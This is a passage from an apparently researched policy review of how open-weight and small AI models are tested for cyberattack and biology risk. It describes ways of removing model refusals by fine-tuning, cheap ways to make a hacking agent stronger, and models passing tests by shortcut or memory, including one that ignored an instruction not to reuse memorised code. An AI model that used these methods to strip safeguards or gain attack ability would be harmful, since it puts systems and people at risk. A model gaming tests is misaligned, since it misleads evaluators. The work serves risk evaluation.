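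A model that could not write the hardest exploits could still occasionally finish a whole attack, and an evaluator who used only ExploitBench would have missed this. The Last Ones is designed to include a route for the attacker, but a badly maintained real network may well have one too.

One success in ten is weak evidence about how often Kimi K3 would succeed, because a true rate of 1% or 40% could easily produce it. Success over a long attack is also very sensitive to reliability. If each of the 32 steps were equally hard, and a model succeeded at each with probability *q*, its chance of finishing would be:

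**P(complete attack) = *q*³²**

A model that finishes one run in ten would then need to succeed at about 93% of steps, while one that finishes six in ten would need about 98%. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps would finish about one run in 1,300. At V4-Pro's price of $1.19 a run, each completed attack would cost about $1,500, which some criminals could afford. Real steps vary in difficulty, so it would help if evaluators of cheap models published where each run stopped as well as the average.

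The gap in writing exploits soon narrowed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open model so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government put it around four months behind the leading American systems. In Anthropic's own run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants compulsory tests for such models, but other testers have found similar ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

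Open models still do worse than closed ones on longer attacks. In a test by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and slightly different set. The gap was smaller in a test by the evaluation company Vals. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals in two simulated company networks, while a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

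AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has modern defences and no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network was still easier than a well-run real one because nobody was watching for intruders, some of the usual Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. All three models are closed. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, one could solve Zero Energy by the middle of 2027.

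### How the test setup changes the score

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly published a badly wrong result for GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that the model first averaged 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2. Staff then found from the records that GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades submissions in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, which mainly affected whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning, and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. GLM-5.3 also reached the most serious level of exploit in eight tasks, compared with one for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

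The weights were the same in both runs. An evaluator who stopped after the first could have certified one of the most capable open hacking models as harmless. The institute warned that a model's failure under one set of conditions does not prove that it lacks the ability. Evaluators are at least as likely to underestimate small models, because these more often format tool calls incorrectly and few evaluators spend days fixing the setup for them.

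Scores can also be too high. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so a model may have seen the fixes or even the exploits in training. The Straits Times reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and so reached correct answers without doing the work the test was meant to measure. Memorised knowledge of old flaws is still useful for attacking software that nobody has updated, but much less useful for finding new flaws.

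Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three tries at each ExploitBench task, counted the best, and reported about 9.8 out of 16, while the Japanese institute allowed one try. Such differences partly explain why estimates of the open models' lag vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) combines many benchmarks, so its estimate may differ from a government's result on a few.

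### Small models shown the right code

None of the open models in these official tests would fit on one home graphics card. The best-known test of smaller ones came from AISLE, a start-up with an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had discovered a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. AISLE then gave the relevant code to eight cheaper models, most of them open, and its founder Fort reports the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

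All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw from a single request, without any tools. The smallest was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully.

A critic then gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated the check with other models, usually three times each:

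| Model | Recognised the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised that the fixed code was safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 (coding model) | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |

These results make the eight-out-of-eight figure much less impressive. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have recognised the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20b gave the same answer for the broken and repaired code in all its runs, so its answers on this flaw carried no information. Even Qwen3-32B, which raised a false alarm in one of three runs, would be hard to use on a whole operating system. If one function in a thousand had a flaw, the model would raise about 333 false alarms for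 each real one. Three runs are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate precisely, and false alarms would matter less to an attacker who could check each alarm automatically.

The main objection to AISLE's test is that the company had already done the hardest part of the search. It isolated the vulnerable function, supplied background about the surrounding system and, for OpenBSD, hinted at the kind of error. The code-scanning company Semgrep ran a test closer to a real search, giving several models tools and the files that contained the two flaws and asking them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw correctly, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

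Fort acknowledges that the hints make the results an upper limit on what the models would find unaided. He replies that a well-designed system narrows the search automatically and gives the model small pieces of code with useful context. Thousands of cheap searches could then find more flaws than a single expensive one. AISLE later used such a system to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, but did not report the same for OpenBSD. AISLE has a commercial reason to argue that the system matters more than the model, since the system is its product. Anthropic benefits if people think that only Mythos can do this work. AISLE published its full transcripts, so anyone can check the answers.

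*Beyond Fable*, by the German security firm SRLabs, reached a conclusion between the two. It tested whether a local model could review code for flaws as well as the best cloud models, using a Qwen model with about 3 billion active parameters on a laptop. The answer was "almost — but only with the right scaffolding", meaning the software that directs the model's work, and the best results came from using the local model together with a cloud one. A small model should therefore count as useful for finding flaws to someone who can build or download a good system around it. The evidence that it helps a beginner find them is much weaker.

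AISLE provides even less evidence about exploits. It asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but none proposed Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest practical obstacle. AISLE didn't have any of them build and run an exploit.

### Small models attacking a practice website

In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) let six small models attack Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop used for training. The models, two of them coding models, ran on a local server in this test for the security company TrustedSec. Each could send web requests and had 5 to 10 turns to complete a task, such as logging in without a password or opening another customer's basket. Each model attempted each of the eight tasks 100 times, for a total of 4,800 runs.

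| Model | Type | Total parameters | Runs passed | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 31 billion | 98.5% | 68 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General | 27 billion | 97.5% | 92 seconds |
| Devstral Small 2 | Coding | 24 billion | 95.6% | 23 seconds |
| Nemotron 3 Super | General | about 87 billion | 92.0% | 50 seconds |
| Qwen3-Coder | Coding | 30 billion | 86.5% | 19 seconds |
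| Qwen3-32B | General | 32 billion | 85.4% | 259 seconds |

McGrath had expected pass rates of 60 to 70%. The two coding models were the fastest, but two general models of similar size scored higher than both. The largest model came only fourth. Qwen3-Coder scored about one percentage point more than the general Qwen3-32B. On one task, Qwen3-Coder could describe the attack correctly but often failed to carry it out, passing only 57% of the time, while every other model passed at least 90%. With only six models, which also differ in age and design, the results cannot establish how much training on code helps.

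McGrath's harder tasks included some in which a model must extract data from a database in stages, with each request depending on the previous answer. Qwen3.5-27B, which had nearly perfect results on the simpler tasks, failed all 256 attempts. McGrath concludes that none of the models could sustain an attack over ten or more dependent steps, but the published counts for database extraction cover only this model.

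The models also had no way to keep notes and could hold only about 8,000 tokens of text at once. Their average runs used about 2,700 to 17,000 tokens, whereas AISI allowed 2.5 million for a single narrow task. Because of these limits, McGrath regards the pass rates as a lower bound. An attacker with ordinary agent software would give the same models far more room to work, so their zero score on database extraction may not last long outside this benchmark.

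Other features of the test made the models look better than they were. All six already had knowledge of Juice Shop, a popular practice target with published solutions. On one task about cracking a password-like key, they passed 98.5% of the time without cracking it. They found an easier way to the same page, and the automatic check tested only the result. McGrath also discarded a task that no model could have completed with the tools provided.

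GPT-OSS-20b, which recognised the FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's test, is missing from the table because it could not call the tools reliably. Someone who knew only AISLE's result would probably overestimate what the model could do in an attack. But TrustedSec's result does not mean the model is useless to attackers, since a person could paste code into it and read the answers.

Newer mid-priced models are better at longer jobs. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports tests by the security company XBOW in which such models could mostly complete moderately complex tasks that their predecessors had failed six months earlier. XBOW's examples, including GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, are cheaper than frontier models but far from small. Results for the reduced versions of large models are mixed. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that DeepSeek V4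 Flash did not achieve a full exploit in any scenario. Anthropic, however, had GLM-5.3-Flash combine two publicly known flaws into a working browser exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, eight hours of model run time and $20.40.

### No official test of a small coding model

No official body appears to have published a cyber test of a small coding model. The British, American and Japanese institutes all chose some of the most capable open models, which makes sense if the aim is to warn defenders how much time they have to prepare. The TrustedSec and AISLE tests also omit Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though both include the later Qwen3-32B. A regulator deciding about such a model would have to rely on a few company tests with minimal setups.

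The results for large models tell us a little about small ones. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 on average got no further than the middle of The Last Ones, so a model that was clearly weaker in every respect would be unlikely to complete it. But smaller models sometimes do better than larger ones on particular tasks. GPT-OSS-120b explained the OpenBSD flaw better than the much larger Kimi K2, and security training can raise a small model's score on some tasks. A regulator could reasonably presume that an ordinary small coding model cannot carry out a long attack alone, but it would be much riskier to presume that the model cannot help with any part of one.

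An official test would need little computing power. Five attempts at each of AISI's 70 narrow tasks would use at most 875 million tokens, and ten runs on The Last Ones another billion. At AISLE's price for GPT-OSS-20b, this would cost about $200. The narrow tasks would also suit small models well, because 43 of the 70 are at the two easiest levels, where small models are likely to differ most. AISI needs harder tests for the frontier, since the best closed models now solve nearly all of even the longest narrow tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

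Most of the expense would be staff time, because somebody has to read the records, repair the setup and rerun the test, as the Japanese institute did, and then repeat this for each new family of models. An institute could start with the few small coding models that people download most, and publish the setup so developers could use it on the rest.

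## Experiments that make a model as dangerous as possible

Most of the test scores above describe models as their developers published them. But a criminal can remove a model's refusals, train it on new material or build better software around it. A few research groups have made such changes to find out how dangerous a model can become, a method called malicious fine-tuning when it involves further training. In these experiments, training removed refusals easily but added only modest skill. Letting a model retry hacking tasks helped more than retraining it.

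### What a test of the released model misses

An ordinary test can miss a dangerous ability that a model already has if the model refuses to answer, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had retrained scored above the expert benchmark of about 20%. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even versions trained only to stop refusing seemed able to put together information about all five stages.

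Developers of open models rarely publish tests of this kind. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. People can also change a model by merging it with another, cutting parts out of it or altering its internal activity, and researchers have no agreed list of the changes an evaluator should try.

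### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and runs on a home computer. OpenAI retrained only the larger model. It assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

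OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. For the biology version, OpenAI then trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and to answer biology questions from public and in-house collections. It also trained the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early trials had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at this task.

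OpenAI compared the result with o3, its leading closed reasoning model at the time, and with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Did retrained gpt-oss reach it? | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a threat | About 20% | Yes | Lower | About level with all three |
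| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | The first but not the second | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2, the closest |
| Errors in published procedures | 42% for the median expert | No | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1, the closest |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | No | Lower | Clearly above all three |

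The one-point lead over o3 means little, and the model card puts o3 ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

These comparisons probably exaggerate gpt-oss's lead over the other open models, because OpenAI did not retrain those models and gave them no web search in its own tests. Without retraining or search, gpt-oss scored about the same as at least one existing open model on most tests.

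The cyber version improved much less. OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly from high-school and college contests, in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, and no model completed an attack on any of them without hints.

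*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives several reasons for the small gain. The original model had never refused a task in the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not help. Web search helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging how long a command would take, mishandling tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and training on a few hundred puzzles did little to correct those faults.

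OpenAI also tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts could add more, but OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a private copy of open-source software for flaws could make that many tries, but on a live system, hundreds of failures would probably alert the defenders.

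OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then released both sizes. It had asked a few outside experts to check its method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

A determined attacker might get somewhat more dangerous capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, because OpenAI used small training sets and simple agent software, and did not try restoring the biology text it had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI could resolve some of this uncertainty by repeating the experiment with better tools, since anyone can still download the same weights.

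If OpenAI could not make the larger model dangerous, an attacker using the same methods would probably also fail with gpt-oss-20b. This inference is safer for biology than for hacking, because the smaller model is much worse at recalling facts but almost as good at coding. It answered 7% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 17% for the larger model, and solved 60.7% of a standard set of software repairs, compared with 62.4%. A developer could therefore test the largest model in a family and quickly check the smaller ones on code, which would save much of the cost of testing them fully.

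The comparison models are all old now, and Chinese developers have since released much stronger open models, including Kimi K3, which has completed a whole simulated attack. So the marginal risk of gpt-oss is lower today than when OpenAI measured it, but OpenAI's results cannot show how dangerous the newer models would become in the same experiments. OpenAI warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

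### What $36 can add to a small coding model

OpenAI imagined a rich attacker and a large model. At the other extreme, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied a cheap attack with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The Princeton-led group allowed eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of about $36. It also ruled out outside help, such as a stronger model or hints from a person. An attacker could improve the agent in five ways:

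1. **Retries.** The agent attempts the same puzzle again from the start.
2. **More steps.** Each attempt can run for longer before it ends.
3. **Prompt rewriting.** After a failure, the model reads the record of its attempt and writes advice for the next one.
4. **Self-training.** The attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at practice puzzles.
5. **Workflow redesign.** The model proposes new versions of the program that directs it, and the attacker keeps the best.

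These methods suit hacking because success is easy to recognise. Retries and prompt rewriting also need a target that the attacker can reset or copy, such as an encrypted file. A login page that locks after a few failures allows only one serious attempt, so the attacker has to improve the agent on practice targets first.

The main test was a set of 36 puzzles from a contest for high-school students, which the group kept separate from the practice puzzles. The original agent solved 58% in a single attempt. Prompt rewriting did best within the budget and raised the score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to just over 81%. The paper's counts of unsolved puzzles show how much of the gain came simply from trying again:

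| Attempts per puzzle | Solved with plain retries | Solved with prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55% |
| 2 | 68% | 69% |
| 5 | 75% | 78% |
| 10 | 81% | 81% |

The two methods are identical on the first attempt, so the gap in the top row is due to chance. Prompt rewriting reached a given score a little sooner, but by the tenth attempt it had almost no advantage.

Retries helped less than one might expect from the 58% baseline. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving every puzzle, its chance of solving one within *k* attempts is:

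**P(solved within *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ**

About seven of the 36 puzzles remained unsolved after ten attempts. If *p* were 58% for every puzzle, two attempts would solve 82% of them and ten would solve nearly all. The actual result was lower because the puzzles differ in difficulty, and some were beyond the model. Retries help when a model can sometimes do a task, but they do little when it lacks the skill. Giving the model more steps has a similar limit. In one run of 60 steps, it began repeating the same output at the fifth step and continued until the end.

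The evidence that self-training helped is mixed. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 33 successful attempts and report that, after five passes through them, it beat the original at every number of attempts allowed. But by their own count, the trained model failed slightly more puzzles when given a single attempt, 16.8 out of 36 compared with 16.2 before. Redesigning the workflow cut these failures to about 13, a reduction that matters more against a target that allows only one attempt.

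The same agent did far worse on harder tests. With one attempt per puzzle, it solved 6.5% of Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from four contests, and about 3% of 200 puzzles from New York University's annual contest. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 30 raised the New York University score only from 2.6% to 3.4%. Retries helped on these tests too, but an agent that solves 3% of puzzles would still solve fewer than 5% after a 40% relative improvement.

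The study shows that an evaluator who gives a small coding model only one attempt can seriously underestimate it on tasks within its reach, but not that spending $36 turns such a model into a capable hacker. Wei and colleagues recommend adding attempts and steps until the score stops rising. They chose a very small budget, and a real attacker could add web search, human advice or more thorough training. Newer models of similar size would also be more capable to begin with.

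Eight hours on an H100 amounts to roughly 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/400,000 of what Alibaba used to train the model. A change that small falls below every compute threshold in existing law, but it might still matter under liability law. Wei argues in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that the ease of modifying a model matters in American negligence cases, which consider whether a risk was foreseeable.

### An 8-billion-parameter model trained on vulnerability data

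A smaller model gained about as much, in relative terms, from specialised training. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, a Cisco-led team (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on data about known vulnerabilities. They then asked it to write demonstration exploits for 68 others and scored each answer out of 26.

The result depended on the kind of flaw. For flaws that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, the average score rose from 6.58 to 9.38, a gain of 42.5%. For path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is meant to use, the score fell from 13.53 to 10.18. Chen and colleagues suspect that path traversal depends more on memorised patterns, while the first kind depends more on long reasoning, which the training encouraged.

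Even on the flaws where it improved, the fine-tuned model scored below Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 10.44 without such training. OpenAI's o3 scored 16.96. Specialising in code also brought no obvious advantage. The 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder scored 11.08, less than a general Qwen3 model half its size.

These scores are a poor measure of danger. Another language model graded the answers by comparing them with a known exploit, and nobody ran the code. Answers also earned marks for good documentation and for avoiding harmful side effects, and the side-effects mark accounted for nearly a third of the 2.8-point gain. The mark for targeting the flaw rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. A test that ran the exploits could have shown a smaller improvement, or a larger one if a few answers now worked.

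### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Because attackers can easily remove refusals, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. One approach, called unlearning, makes a trained model forget a subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. The alternative is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject.

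In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of terms to find documents about biological threats. In the strict version, they removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

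O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned by using questions about safe biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the questions came without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing subject to the filtered models. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the post-training methods.

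However, this protection is cheap to overcome. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100, which costs about $40 at the price in the Princeton study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also puts the cost of such attacks at tens of dollars, and adds that nobody knows how much the need to find suitable training text would hold attackers back. This experiment used an existing research collection of about 24,000 documents and trained on it twice.

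Filtering has a second weakness that matters more for agents. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when O'Brien and colleagues gave it to them, as a search tool would. Another safeguard helped against this, but none stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The models were far weaker than current ones of the same size, and a stronger model might make better use of the information it found.

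Filtering out only some of the hazardous data may achieve nothing. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss and filtered out some hazardous text. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced this way. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they performed about equally well on biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

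### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants to publish a model without virology and also offer the full version to vetted laboratories would have to train two. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), from the company AE Studio and researchers at Anthropic, describes a method that requires training only one. It adds small blocks to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology block always learns from the text, while the general part learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the block afterwards removes much of what the model knew about virology.

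The researchers tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a block worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Because each of the four blocks can be kept or deleted, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. The method also beat filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the data. Missing labels are a realistic problem because nobody can label a huge training set perfectly.

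Before releasing a model openly, a developer could delete its sensitive blocks. Nobody who downloaded the model could then switch those blocks back on. AE Studio says Amodei has cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

The evidence is still early. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens of text, 1/600 of what O'Brien's group used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it. Some knowledge also remains after deletion. In a trial with children's stories, a model without the block for one topic predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through training. The researchers have tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, have not yet trained one to follow instructions, and report that Anthropic does not use the method in its products.

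### Whether filtering could work for coding models

Virology is easy to leave out of a coding model's training data, but hacking uses the same skills as writing and fixing ordinary software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists offensive hacking and defensive security among the closely linked abilities for which it is still unclear how much filtering helps.

The modular experiments do not settle whether a developer can separate hacking ability from ordinary coding ability. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity block on security research papers and used ordinary code to train the general part of the model. They measured how well the model predicted such papers, but did not test whether it could break into computer systems. Their block for specialised code contained Lisp, a programming language that is rare in training data. A developer can automatically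 separate Lisp from other code because it looks different, but a harmful program can look much like a harmless one.

A developer could still remove collections of exploits, malware and published solutions to hacking contests from the training data. A beginner would then get less ready-made help from the model alone, but an attacker could paste the same material into the prompt or let the model search for it. The gpt-oss results suggest another limit, because most of that model's failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which developers are working hard to correct in coding agents. A model trained without security texts could therefore become better at hacking as it becomes a better coding agent.

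Filtering could also make the model worse at its intended job. A coding model that has seen few examples of vulnerable code may overlook flaws when reviewing a program, or write more of them itself. None of these experiments measured this trade-off by training two otherwise identical coding models, one of them without security material, and comparing them on both attacks and repairs.

Deletable blocks would let a developer keep the security knowledge for approved customers, but defenders who must run a model on their own machines would lose it. For a small coding model, it is more practical to filter out biology and measure hacking ability directly, giving the model many attempts and making a serious effort to fine-tune it.

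## Trials that measure what people can do with a model

Uplift is how much more harm a person could do with a model than without it, so testing a model on its own measures uplift only indirectly. Only a randomised uplift trial measures it directly. Researchers recruit people, usually without expert knowledge, and randomly divide them into two groups. One group gets the model as well as ordinary tools such as web search, while the other gets only the ordinary tools. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare their success rates. Because the groups were assigned randomly, they should be alike on average in every way except access to the model.

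A trial's result depends on which tools the control group can use. Anthropic gives its control groups basic internet access because that is the easiest alternative for most people to get. The other trials described here also compare AI with no AI. That comparison usually overstates the marginal risk of one more small open model, since anyone can already download others. To measure marginal risk, researchers would have to give the control group the best open models already public.

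### RAND's cyber trial and the agents that followed

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 157 people, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, between September 2025 and January 2026. The challenges covered network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and together made up three complete attack chains. Half of the participants could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of them closed.

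RAND generally found no statistically significant uplift from AI in completing the attack chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that AI helped them start and keep going more than it helped them finish. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

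Safeguards probably lowered the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. Someone using an equally capable open model with its refusals removed would not have lost this time.

Within a month of publishing the trial, RAND reported a very different result. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, whereas the people in the trial had up to eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

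The models were newer, and they now worked as agents. A participant with a chatbot had to understand its advice, type the commands and report the errors, whereas Claude Code ran the commands and read the errors itself, so the participant's lack of skill mattered much less. Because RAND made both changes at once, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

The second study was not a randomised trial, and its operators were researchers who knew the challenges. One model also built on an earlier model's progress on one target, which saved time and money. The targets had no active defenders. But a control group adds little when an agent quickly completes tasks that nearly all the earlier participants failed, so the conclusion that novices can now do such tasks is convincing for unpatched, unmonitored systems.

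Neither RAND study names an open-weight model. The largest open models had probably reached the same level by the summer of 2026, since GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks. If small models trail the frontier by one to two years, they would reach that level in 2027 or early 2028.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They were given eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials and no teacher. One group could use the then-current closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, without the safety classifiers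 that normally block dangerous exchanges.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with any effect from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

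On other measures, the AI group did somewhat better. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks together, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hands-on technique is easier to learn from a video.

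One explanation for the weak result is that novices lacked practical skill, which is hard to get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces of DNA. The notebooks showed that only 33 had used the right pieces in their final attempt, and only 29 had also used the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

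Wrong advice had therefore stopped some people before their laboratory skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might now find more uplift from frontier models. Small models recall facts poorly and will probably keep making such mistakes for longer, although no trial has tested this.

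### Biology on a screen and on paper

AI helped much more when the work was entirely digital. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices who could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models had an accuracy of about 17%, compared with 5% for those without AI. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so accuracy rose by a smaller factor, about 3.4. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

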